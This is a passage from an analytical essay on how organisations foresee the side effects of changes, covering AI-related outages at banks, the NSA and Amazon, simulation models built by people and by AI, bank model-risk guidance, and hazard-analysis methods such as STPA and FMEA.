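AI may have contributed indirectly to some of the other outages. AI systems can now find many security flaws in software quickly. Attackers can use similar systems, so banks and government agencies feel pressure to install patches as soon as possible. The disputed claim is that they installed so many so quickly that the patches themselves caused outages.

According to three anonymous sources in a Washington Sun report, bank executives and the NSA told members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws had overwhelmed their systems. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the report. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reported that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, then linked badly installed patches to both the NSA outage and the banking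 outages.

The organisations' own statements were more limited. JPMorgan blamed "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system", according to *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026). The NSA described a "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance".

Based on such statements, Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026) rated the Washington Sun's central claim misleading. It rated the broader idea, that AI-driven patching had caused the wave of outages, as unproven. "Unproven" seems right, but the official statements contradict the anonymous ones less than Crosscheck suggests, because installing patches is often part of routine maintenance and a patch can introduce or expose a software bug.

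Some officials and executives have since said similar things on the record. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the disruptions to many organisations patching and upgrading old systems around the same time. He linked the NSA outage to patches for PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*. On 24 November, Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, reported that Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, had blamed recent glitches on real-time AI cybersecurity patching.

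The evidence that patching was a cause is therefore fairly good for the NSA. It is weaker for JPMorgan, because Moynihan runs a different bank and was speaking about banking glitches in general. It is even less certain that AI found the flaws those patches were meant to fix. Patches caused outages long before AI could find security flaws, so only their number would be new.

Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Stanciuc cites. That is about eight times as many fixes and about 68 times as many pairs of fixes that could interact, although no customer uses every product they affect. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in working on flaws found by an Anthropic model.

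Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". If so, approvers know that the patch meets its stated requirement of closing a security flaw, but not what depends on the software it alters. Shah calls this a failure of implementation. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance agrees that staff lack the time to test every update, but thinks the disruption is worth accepting because the repair is necessary. Steinhauer compares it to closing a cracked bridge rather than letting it collapse, and expects fewer fixes once the underlying problems are gone.

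Suppose an untested patch has a 1% chance of causing an outage that costs £1 million, while delaying it a week for testing carries a 1% chance of a break-in that costs £20 million. Installing the patch at once costs £10,000 on average and waiting costs £200,000, so installing it at once is the better decision. But an organisation that installs 100 such patches has a 63% chance of at least one outage, if the risks are independent. An outage therefore does not show that installing the patch was a bad decision, though it may show that the organisation had not prepared for the combined risk of many patches.

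JPMorgan's outage also shows how an organisation's boundary can hide a system-wide effect. The bank said the problem was not systemic, because other banks slowed down only in transactions with JPMorgan. That probably reassured regulators, but customers of other banks still had to wait to send money to Chase customers, regardless of whose computer had the bug.

### Amazon's outages of March 2026

Four serious incidents hit Amazon's shopping site in one week in early March 2026, including a six-hour outage in which customers could not check out or see prices. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) compares two accounts of the cause.

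The Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document that Amazon had prepared for a meeting about the incidents. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of the previous year. Somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. The newspaper also quoted Amazon as saying that the incidents had a "high blast radius", meaning that one failed change affected a large part of the system.

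Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent "inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

These accounts overlap more than they appear to. A change that an engineer makes on an agent's advice is AI-assisted, even if a person types every line. The real disagreement is about whether there was one such incident or a pattern. The deletion looks suspicious, but drafts written before an investigation often contain guesses, and a careful editor would also remove a wrong one. Amazon has a commercial reason to play down problems with AI tools, since it sells them and has urged its own engineers to use them.

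Amazon's case is the more interesting one for assessing solutions, because everyone involved could have acted sensibly. The wiki page presumably described the system correctly when it was written. The system then changed, and the agent had an old description with nothing to show that it was out of date or when it had stopped being true. The engineer received an answer that was probably clear and confidently worded, and so had less reason to check its origin than if a colleague had said, "I think the wiki still covers this."

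This is a practical problem for the idea that good documentation can replace what designers know. Documents go out of date, and an agent can spread outdated information much faster than people who have to find and read the document. Somebody who had recently worked on the system might have spotted the error at once, as Naur's group A did when it read group B's proposals.

The incident also shows the weakness of sorting changes by who wrote them. According to *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026), the Financial Times reported that Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, but Amazon denied this. A rule that covered only AI-written code would have missed the one AI-related incident that Amazon acknowledges, and extending it to all AI-assisted work would mean relying on engineers to report where each idea came from.

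Neither Roytburg nor Rogelberg describes the tests the change had passed, so we cannot tell whether an ordinary check should have caught it. But Amazon seemed to think its checks needed strengthening. In internal documents that CNBC obtained, Amazon said that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established, and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site.

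### What cases of failure cannot show

People study these cases because they went badly, which is also why CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update and the stock market's 2010 "flash crash" are well known. The cases show how a change can pass its checks and still do great harm, but not how often this happens. Anthropic alone merges thousands of changes a day, and almost nobody writes about the ones that work.

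The same bias makes it hard to tell which practices are dangerous. Suppose investigators examine ten failed changes and find that nine had skipped a particular test. If 90% of all changes skip that test, the investigators would expect this result even if the test were useless. To learn whether the test helps, they would also have to count the successful changes that skipped it.

Organisations often fail to record successes even when a record would be useful. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, when a third pilot happened to be in the cockpit. That crew cut the power to the stabiliser and landed safely. Their entry in the maintenance log left out the shaking control column and the procedure they had used, so the next crew and the engineers on the ground did not learn how serious the fault was.

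Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge the evidence. In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of an obscure nineteenth-century war and asked how likely each of several outcomes had been. Those he told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than those he told nothing, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew. Someone who has read about MCAS can easily see the link from a sensor to a tired pilot's attention, but an engineer in 2016 would have had to pick it out from thousands of other possible links, nearly all harmless.

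Organisations can less easily claim that a problem was clear only in hindsight when their staff wrote down a warning beforehand, as Boeing's did after the 2012 simulator test. But a large project produces many warnings, and investigators naturally quote the ones that proved right. Judging an organisation fairly would require knowing how many other equally alarming test results never led to a problem.

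The depth of an investigation affects its conclusions too. Congress could demand Boeing's internal messages, and accident investigators had flight recorders. Microsoft investigated itself, and the public knows about the bank outages mainly from spokespeople and anonymous sources. Boeing's failure may seem to involve more concealment than Microsoft's partly because outsiders had the power to look for it.

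An organisation can collect better evidence of how well it foresees the effects of changes. Before each release, reviewers could write down which other departments or systems they expect the change to affect, and how. Comparing these predictions with what happened, for successful changes as well as failures, would show how often the reviewers missed an effect and how often they predicted one that did not occur.

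## Can a simulation of the system stand in for understanding it?

Reviewers who write down what they expect a change to affect still have to work out those effects, and people do this badly in their heads when a system has feedback loops and delays. Model-based oversight replaces their mental model with an explicit one. A computer can trace the consequences through hundreds of steps, but only through the causes and effects that the modeller included.

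### What different models represent

A system dynamics model of a hospital contains stocks, such as the number of patients on the recovery ward, and the rates at which patients arrive and leave. These models suit problems that build up slowly, like a backlog, but they don't represent individual patients, so they treat everyone in a stock as alike.

An agent-based model represents individual people or firms, each following its own rules. A programmer could model Braess's road network this way by creating 4,000 drivers and having a few switch each morning to whichever route had been faster. The programmer would not need to know about the paradox, because the drivers' choices would produce it once the link opened. But the result depends on the rules, and modellers often have to guess how people decide.

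Discrete-event simulation follows items, such as patients or car parts, through a series of steps and queues. Engineers use it to plan factories, and a hospital could use it to estimate how often its recovery ward would fill up.

A digital twin is a model of a particular system that keeps receiving data from it, and it can contain any of these other models. A hospital's twin would show how many beds were free this morning. Live data describe the current state of the system, but not how people will respond to a solution nobody has tried.

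Metcalf and Schoenberg (2026), in *BEAMS*, argue that people cannot responsibly use AI on social problems unless it builds explicit simulation models. Hospital directors who simply ask an AI whether to buy scheduling software get an opinion. If the AI also builds a model, they can see that the model assumes patients stay on the ward for two days, change that to three and run it again. Schoenberg works for a company that sells modelling software, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but being able to check and change the assumptions is a real advantage.

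### A firm that automates its junior work

Suppose a firm has 100 expert reviewers. Each year 10% of them leave and the firm promotes ten juniors to replace them. The firm is considering an AI system that would take over most of the juniors' work and immediately raise output by 40%. Catalini and colleagues expect such a firm to end up with fewer experts. A small system dynamics model can show how many fewer and when.

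The modeller starts by drawing a boundary around what the model will cover. This one includes the reviewers, the promotions and the work to be checked, and leaves out pay, customers and hiring from other firms. Then come the causal links. Promotions add to the stock of reviewers, departures reduce it, and the AI system reduces promotions because juniors get less practice. The firm's personnel records supply the parameters, which are the 10% leaving rate and the ten promotions. Together these give

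reviewers next year = 0.9 × reviewers this year + promotions

Before using the model, the modeller checks whether it reproduces the past. The model starts with 100 reviewers, subtracts ten and adds ten promotions, so the total stays at 100, which matches the firm's steady numbers.

The modeller can now insert the solution. Suppose promotions fall from ten a year to four. After one year the firm has 94 reviewers. The number keeps falling towards 40, the level at which the 10% who leave equal the four who join. The gap between the actual number and 40 starts at 60 and shrinks by a tenth each year, so

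reviewers after t years = 40 + 60 × 0.9^t

This gives about 75 reviewers after five years and 61 after ten.

Whether 61 is too few depends on how much each reviewer can check. If AI tools double that amount, the firm needs 70 reviewers for its 40% higher output. For the first six years it has more than enough, so its managers see higher output and spare review capacity, and anyone who objected to the AI system looks wrong. In the seventh year the number of reviewers falls below 70, and the firm cannot quickly promote more people because its juniors haven't had the practice.

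Finally, the modeller varies the assumptions. If the firm still promotes seven people a year, it has about 80 reviewers after ten years and never fewer than 70. The table shows the first year that ends with fewer than 70 reviewers if the leaving rate also changes once the AI system arrives.

| Reviewers leaving each year | 4 promotions a year | 7 promotions a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | Year 11 | Never |
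| 10% | Year 7 | Never |
| 12% | Year 5 | Year 10 |

At the current rate of departures, the assessment of the AI system depends on whether the firm would make four promotions a year or seven while using it, and perhaps nobody has measured this. The personnel records show how many juniors became reviewers when they did the work themselves, but not how many would be ready if AI did most of it. The firm might need several years to find out.

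The model is still useful because it shows that the firm must promote at least seven juniors a year to keep 70 reviewers when 10% leave each year. Managers who knew this could track promotions and act years before the shortage, which they could not predict from output and costs.

### Several models can fit the same past

In the model above, promotions stay at four however many reviewers remain. But juniors learn partly from reviewers, so another modeller might assume that, with the AI system in place, the firm promotes one junior for every 25 reviewers. That assumption also gives four promotions in the first year.

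| Years after the change | Reviewers, if promotions stay at 4 | Reviewers, if promotions are 1 for every 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 94 |
| 3 | 84 | 83 |
| 10 | 61 | 54 |
| 20 | 47 | 29 |

Both versions fit the firm's past perfectly, because with a constant 100 reviewers, ten promotions a year is the same as one for every ten reviewers. Three years after the change, they still differ by less than one person. The link that one modeller left out makes a large difference only later, when the firm has already committed itself.

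*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that a model of a natural system can never be fully verified. A mathematician can prove a statement about a closed system, in which the symbols mean only what people have defined them to mean. Natural systems are open, so something outside the model can always intervene, and modellers have to fill gaps in their measurements with assumptions. If the model's output disagrees with the data, something in the model is wrong, but agreement doesn't show that the model is right, because many other models may fit the same data. The same limit applies to a computer-checked proof about a real system, which holds only as far as its model of the world does.

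Two errors can also cancel out. Suppose 12 of the firm's reviewers actually leave each year and it hires two from competitors. A model that misses both facts still predicts a steady 100 reviewers. Its prediction goes wrong only when something affects one error and not the other, for example if competitors automate their junior work and there is nobody left to hire.

A common safeguard is to fit the model to one part of the historical data and test it on the rest. Oreskes and colleagues object that models usually fail this test at first, so modellers adjust them until they pass. By then they have used all the data for fitting and have none left for testing. An organisation can avoid this by having someone else withhold the test data until the model is finished, and by recording the first result.

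Oreskes and colleagues would prefer modellers to stop calling models "validated", because the word suggests that a model has passed once and for all. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, notes that some ecologists consider validation essential and others consider it impossible. Rykiel counts a model as valid if it performs well enough for its intended use, so a model can be validated, but only for a particular purpose. A model that is good enough for planning next month's shifts may be useless for deciding whether to automate junior work.

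### How well have models predicted the future?

Hydrologists have compared the forecasts of old groundwater models with what happened. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five such studies in which none of the models had predicted the future accurately. Typically, the modellers had either misunderstood how the system worked or failed to anticipate a change in it, such as a change in climate. Several models also relied on records too short to show the full range of natural conditions. Five models are a small sample, but an organisation that models its own departments from two years of records faces the same difficulties.

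The best-known system dynamics model has had a more ambiguous record. For *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a team at MIT modelled the world's population, industry, food, resources and pollution, and published several scenarios. In *Update to Limits to Growth* (2021), Gaya Herrington compared four of them with almost 50 years of data. The two that fitted best both show growth stopping at about this time, followed by a collapse in one and only a moderate decline in the other. The four scenarios had not diverged much by 2020, so the data could not show whether a collapse would follow, which is what most readers cared about.

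The model that best reproduces a system's past may not be the best at predicting its future. In a recent climate science test, *SciExam for ENSO* (2026), AI agents built models of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, from 35 years of observations. The benchmark's reference, a published model, scored 0.727 for reproducing the observed statistics, higher than any of the agents' models. It scored 0.157 on predictive skill, lower than most of them. A manager who chose the model that best matched past observations would have picked the published one.

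However, a decision often doesn't require an accurate forecast. The reviewer model could be wrong about the number of reviewers in year ten and still be right that four promotions a year cannot sustain 70 reviewers. Oreskes and colleagues similarly think models are most useful for exploring "what if" questions, finding out which measurements are most needed and challenging existing beliefs. They advise scientists to be suspicious when asked to use a model to confirm a result chosen in advance. The same suspicion is warranted when a department commissions a model of a solution it has already decided to buy.

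### What the model leads managers to see

A model also influences what people pay attention to. If the hospital's model includes the operating theatres and the recovery ward but not the ambulance service, the directors will never see an ambulance queue, even if they run it a thousand times with different parameters. They may still be more confident than if they had no model, because they have tested the software under so many conditions.

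Modellers tend to start with the numbers that are easy to obtain. The hospital knows exactly how long its operations take, but probably has no figure for how often ward staff delay a discharge because the patient's family cannot come until evening. A modeller who leaves out these delays for lack of data in effect sets them to zero, which is almost certainly wrong, so a rough guess would be better.

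Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues warn in *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (2025) that automation could make such omissions worse. Language models learn from written material, and much of what people know about a system has never been written down. Jay Forrester, who founded system dynamics, held that modellers could learn some of it only by living and working where people make the decisions. A nurse may know that discharges stop at four o'clock because the hospital pharmacy closes, but may never have had a reason to write it down.

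Group model building is meant to bring this knowledge into the model. A facilitator gathers people from the affected departments, who together draw a diagram of the causes and effects. A modeller turns the diagram into a simulation, and the group checks whether it behaves as they expect. For the scheduling software, the group would ideally include a nurse from the ward and someone from the ambulance service. Whoever chooses the participants has therefore set much of the model's boundary before the first meeting.

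Etiënne Rouwette, Jac Vennix and Theo van Mullekom (2002) reviewed 107 cases in *Group Model Building Effectiveness*. Most reports were positive. Participants said they had learned about the problem, communicated better and come closer to agreement. But most studies had no comparison group, and people are more likely to write up a project that went well. Agreement is also ambiguous, since a group can agree on a wrong model. There is much better evidence that groups find the process worthwhile than that they foresee more side effects afterwards.

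### Models built by AI

Until recently, few organisations could model every important proposal, because building a model took an expert weeks or months. AI is changing this, and researchers have begun to measure the quality of the models it builds.

Most tests in system dynamics concern causal loop diagrams, which show what affects what and in which direction. In early 2025, Schoenberg and colleagues tested 11 language models on turning plain descriptions into diagrams and on following instructions, such as a limit on the number of variables. The best, GPT-4.5, scored 92.9%. GPT-4o found every link but had trouble with links where both variables decrease. For example, "Fewer reviewers lead to fewer promotions" is a positive link because both move in the same direction. Students of the method often get this wrong too.

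In *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, Leitch (2026) ran newer models on a larger set of tests. The table shows how many tests some of these models passed.

| Model | Turning text into a diagram (24 tests) | Adding to an existing diagram (8 tests) | Causal reasoning (3 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 24 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 8 | 0 |
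| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21 | 6 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 23 | 1 | 2 |

The tests of turning text into diagrams use invented words, such as "more blickets cause fewer daxes", so the AI cannot rely on what it already knows. In the causal reasoning tests, according to Metcalf and Schoenberg, the AI reads a short description of a real situation, such as a pandemic, and must include every variable and link that experts consider essential, so one missing link fails the test. Of the three tasks, this is the closest to noticing that scheduling software could hold up ambulances, and the models did worst on it. But three tests are far too few to measure an ability, the scoring is strict, and AI companies have released much stronger models since.

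When an organisation inserts a proposed solution into a model, it is adding to an existing diagram. Many of the models that Leitch ran on a local computer failed nearly all the tests of this task. They dropped existing links and invented new ones, so anyone using them to assess a proposal would have assessed it in a different system from the one in the diagram.

AI agents have since progressed from diagrams to working simulations. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026) tested an agent on 18 factory-modelling tasks, from single machines to whole production lines. The agent built a valid model in 93 of 108 attempts, taking about two minutes each. In 2025, a panel of experts expected that AI would not be able to build a simulation and run the experiments needed to answer a question for another one to two decades.

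All the failed models ran normally and gave wrong answers. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira could find the errors only by comparing the agent's models with reference models they already had. An organisation modelling its own hospital or firm has no such reference. If about one model in seven is wrong and looks the same as the correct ones, a director who accepts the result is approving another solution that nobody in the organisation designed or understands.

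Building a second model independently can catch such errors. If each model has a 14% chance of being wrong, and the errors are unrelated, both will be wrong only about 2% of the time, and a disagreement between them shows that something needs checking. A misleading description could still lead both agents to make the same error, but the method worked in the study's industrial case. One agent rebuilt a published model of a robotic welding workshop in two different programs, and comparing the results exposed a mistake in the original, which experts had built. After the mistake was corrected, all three models agreed to within 1%.

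This agreement shows that the models matched one another, but it doesn't show that they matched the workshop. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira leave users to compare the model with the real system. AI has made it easy to turn a description of a system into a simulation, so more of the remaining work is getting the description right. For the firm with 100 reviewers, an agent could write the equation in seconds, but it could not predict any better than the managers whether promotions will fall to four or to seven.

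### Simulated people

Some researchers now have language models play the people affected by a solution, instead of guessing at rules for how those people will respond. A hospital could describe its surgeons to an AI, tell each simulated surgeon about the new scheduling software and see whether any of them start booking longer slots.

Early results were encouraging. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed more than 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which simulated each person. The simulations matched people's answers to a large social survey 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when they retook it two weeks later.

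A broader test in 2025, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* by Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues, was less favourable. It included 19 studies comparing real people with simulated versions built from their answers to hundreds of earlier questions. The simulated answers were about 75% accurate, but simulations given only details such as a person's age and sex were just as accurate. The correlation between people's answers and those of their simulated versions was only about 0.2, although including the earlier answers improved it.

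The two figures are compatible because accuracy here measures how close a simulated answer is to the real one. On a scale from 1 to 5, a simulation that always answered 3 would be 75% accurate for everyone who answered 2 or 4, but could not tell those people apart. The simulated people's answers also varied less than real people's. This makes system-wide effects harder to find, because they can start with a minority. If 5% of surgeons would book longer slots and the others would copy them a month later, a simulation full of typical surgeons would miss the change.

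People also answer surveys one question at a time, whereas in a road network or a hospital they react to one another. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg (2025) reviewed simulations in which many AI agents interact, and found that researchers often judged them by whether the behaviour seemed believable. Language models are very good at producing believable behaviour, so passing this test is little evidence that real people would do the same. For now, simulated people seem more useful for suggesting responses that planners had not thought of than for estimating how common those responses would be.

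### Rules for relying on a model

Banks use models to decide whom to lend to and how much money to hold against losses, and their regulators have thought about the dangers of relying on them for longer than most. In 2011 the Federal Reserve issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, telling banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", in which objective, informed people look for a model's limitations and can get it changed. It said that this depends on incentives, competence and influence. A junior analyst who finds a serious flaw may lack the influence to get the model changed, and a consultant who hopes for more work may lack the incentive to criticise it.

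In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and asks for much of what the evidence on forecasting suggests. Banks should compare a model's output with real outcomes and consider whether several models share an assumption that could make them fail together. When they buy a model, they should try to understand its design even if the vendor keeps the code secret. They should normally validate a model before using it, but if they urgently need it sooner, they can limit its use or monitor it more closely.

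The guidance is not binding and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of models.

A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies leave banks to apply their own risk management to these systems. A statistical formula that scores loan applications is therefore covered, but an AI agent that reads and approves them is not. If a bank had an agent build a simulation of its branches, the simulation would probably count as a model, but the agent would not.

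The exclusion may be temporary. The OCC announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026), its notice to banks about the new guidance, that the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including agentic AI. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite approach to the agencies.

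In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for judging how banks use generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence", following a presidential order. The OCC suggests classifying each use by the possible consequences of failure, how much authority the AI has and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be more dangerous than an advanced one that only drafts internal documents. This improves on the April guidance, whose definition of a model excludes simple rule-based software.

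Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no requirements for banks either. According to its summary, some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for these systems, and banks could also consider whether a decision is reversible and what else depends on it. To classify an AI agent by the consequences of its failure, a bank must first work out those consequences, including any for other banks and their customers.

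## Can structured hazard and impact assessments find effects before they happen?

A bank can give its staff a fixed procedure for identifying what a failure could harm. Engineers use such procedures to find hazards in aircraft and power stations, and many governments require something similar before they approve a mine, issue a regulation or use an algorithm to decide who gets a benefit. Most of these assessments consist of questions that people must answer in writing, including questions about people and systems the designers never meant to affect. Unlike simulations, they do not calculate what will happen.

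### STPA in four steps

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of finding hazards. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) treats safety as a matter of control. Harm occurs when a person or machine gives an instruction that is unsafe in the circumstances, or gives a safe one that nobody carries out properly.

Imagine a bank where an AI system looks for security flaws and recommends patches. An operations manager approves each patch, and an automatic installer puts it on the servers that handle payments.

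The bank's analysts start by listing the losses they want to prevent, which can be anything that somebody with a stake in the bank would find unacceptable. They choose three: customers cannot reach their money, thieves steal from accounts, and other banks' customers wait for payments. The third would not appear in a patch's specification. They then list the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Here the hazards are that the bank cannot process payments and that its servers have a known flaw. They leave "a faulty patch" off this list because it is only one possible cause, and naming causes this early makes it easy to overlook others.

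In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Downward arrows show instructions and upward arrows show feedback. A risk committee sets deadlines for the manager, the manager approves patches, and the installer starts and stops each installation. The servers report to the installer, and the installer reports to the manager. Drawing the arrows can expose a missing one. At this bank, the payments team knows which day most salaries go out, but nobody has arranged for it to tell the manager.

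Third, the analysts take each instruction and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| Type of unsafe action | Example at the bank | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The manager does not approve a patch while attackers are using the flaw | Known flaw |
| Given wrongly | The manager approves a patch that removes a feature the payments software needs | No payments |
| Mistimed | The installer restarts the main servers before the backup servers are ready | No payments |
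| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The installer keeps going after the first patched servers have stopped processing payments | No payments |

Each entry includes the circumstances, because approving a patch is normally safe. The analysts can turn an entry into a requirement by reversing it, so the last row becomes "the installer must stop if patched servers stop processing payments".

Leveson and Thomas say that the four categories are provably complete, but analysts can still miss things that belong in them. For example, the word "mistimed" prompts them to think about timing, but someone still has to know about the salaries.

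The fourth step is to find scenarios that could cause each unsafe action. A common cause is a false belief about the system. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which had sensors on its legs to detect the ground. The legs probably shook as they unfolded, the sensors registered a touchdown, and the software switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

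The bank's installer could make a similar mistake. Suppose it checks each patched server by sending a message and waiting for a reply, and a patch leaves the servers able to reply but unable to process payments. The installer would record each server as healthy and move on to the next until none could process payments. Once the analysts find this scenario, they can have the installer send a small test payment instead.

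New users of STPA often get stuck when building scenarios. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal procedure for this step that would also help reviewers find gaps.

### Harm when nothing breaks

Older methods concentrate on failures. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list a system's components, consider how each could fail and trace the effects upwards. In fault tree analysis, they start with an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

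Both methods can miss the problem with the bank's installer because every part meets its specification. The patch closes the flaw, the servers reply, and the installer moves on when it gets a reply. Leveson and Thomas describe a real case from Washington state, where a car rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. Drivers took the cars onto ferries and switched off their engines, and the device worked as designed, disabling the cars when the ferries moved. The cars could not drive off at the other end, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

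Leveson and Thomas argue that analysts can study components separately only if they behave the same way alone as together and do not form feedback loops. This resembles Simon's idea of near-decomposability. FMEA can cover software, because analysts can count a wrong answer as a failure. But someone examining the anti-theft device would still have had to think of ferries to find the problem.

FMEA does have a built-in way to rank problems. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, used the usual formula:

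risk priority = severity × probability × difficulty of detection

In one assessment of a system that brakes a car automatically, each hazard's score was the product of three factors, each rated from 1 to 5. A failure to switch back to manual braking scored 80 (5 × 4 × 4). An attacker pretending to be one of the car's sensors scored only 15 (5 × 1 × 3), although the harm could be just as severe. Sulaman and colleagues warn that such scores can mislead. The scores also depend on individual judgements, such as Boeing's assumption about how quickly pilots would react on the 737 MAX.

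### Does STPA find more?

Leveson and Thomas, who teach and promote STPA, report that in every comparison with older methods, it found everything those methods did and more, in less time. Other researchers' results favour STPA less consistently.

For *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) trained 21 students at the University of Stuttgart to use three methods. Each group of seven used every method once, on a different system each time: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system.

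| Method | Share of safety requirements listed | Types of requirement covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

The first column adds up to 100%, so it appears to compare the lengths of the groups' lists. It does not show that STPA found 44% of everything there was to find. STPA took longer than FMEA but produced about 10% more requirements per minute. However, each method's figures come from only three group reports, and the groups using STPA may have run out of time in the two-hour sessions.

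Sulaman and colleagues found much less difference between the two methods. One researcher analysed the automatic braking system with STPA and found 22 hazards, and another used FMEA and found 21. Thirteen hazards appeared in both analyses. FMEA found eight that STPA missed, which contradicts the claim that STPA finds everything the older methods do. But STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for errors in communication between components. Teikari, who reviewed the methods for Finland's VTT research centre, likewise reports that STPA has found some faults that the older methods overlooked.

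The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both analyses missed. STPA found 13 of FMEA's 21 hazards, or 62%. If its 22 hazards were also 62% of all those in the system, there were about 36 in total. The two analyses found 30 between them, so they missed about six. The real number is probably higher, because a hazard that is hard to find with one method is often hard to find with the other. Still, an organisation with time for two analyses may find more hazards by using two methods than by repeating one.

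Time seriously limits this kind of analysis. Seven students spent 116 minutes analysing a small system, which is about 13.5 hours of work in total. At that rate, analysing each of the 1,400 or so security fixes that Microsoft issued in October 2026 would take about 19,000 hours. The bank would do better to analyse its process for approving and installing patches, and to repeat the analysis when the process changes. Requiring a test payment would also protect it against future patches.

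### Environmental predictions

These comparisons count the hazards on lists, but do not show how many would have caused harm. Environmental impact assessments provide better evidence because developers predict a project's effects before it gets permission, and researchers can later check what happened.

*Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* examined 865 predictions from 28 British projects. The researchers could check only 488 (56%) of them. They judged 383 accurate or nearly accurate, which is 78% of the predictions they could check but only 44% of the total.

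R. C. Buckley's 1991 audit of Australian assessments, cited in Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments*, was less favourable. Buckley tested only important predictions that gave a number, and their average accuracy was 44%, with a standard error of five percentage points. Predictions were less accurate when the impact turned out worse than expected (33%) than when it was no worse (53%), so the errors that matter most for safety were also the largest on average. Together, the three averages imply that the impact was worse than predicted in nearly half the cases.

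The British and Australian results are less contradictory than they look. Buckley's 44% is the average score of the predictions, not the share that were right. A prediction such as "traffic will increase slightly" can also count as nearly accurate much more easily than one that gives a number of vehicles.

Both audits started from what the assessors had written down, so neither could measure how often an assessor left out an effect. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, published by the Environment Institute of Australia and New Zealand, a professional body, reports that assessors rarely miss an impact entirely but often overestimate or underestimate it. This is encouraging, but roads and mines have long records of earlier effects, and assessors of a new kind of AI system have much less evidence to draw on.

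### What regulations turn out to cost

Governments also forecast the effects of new rules. In *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) compared cost forecasts for 28 rules, mostly American, with later studies of the actual costs. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three. In a 1999 draft, they said they generally counted a forecast as accurate if the actual cost came within 25% of it.

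A rule can cost less than forecast because it did less than planned. Suppose a regulator expects 100 factories to spend $1 million each on cleaner equipment, but 30 of them ignore the rule. The forecast cost per factory was right, but the total cost is $70 million instead of $100 million, and the air is dirtier than the regulator promised. For the two main federal agencies in the study, forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution or other harm avoided were too low about as often as too high. The errors in total cost came largely from misjudging how much harm the rules would prevent.

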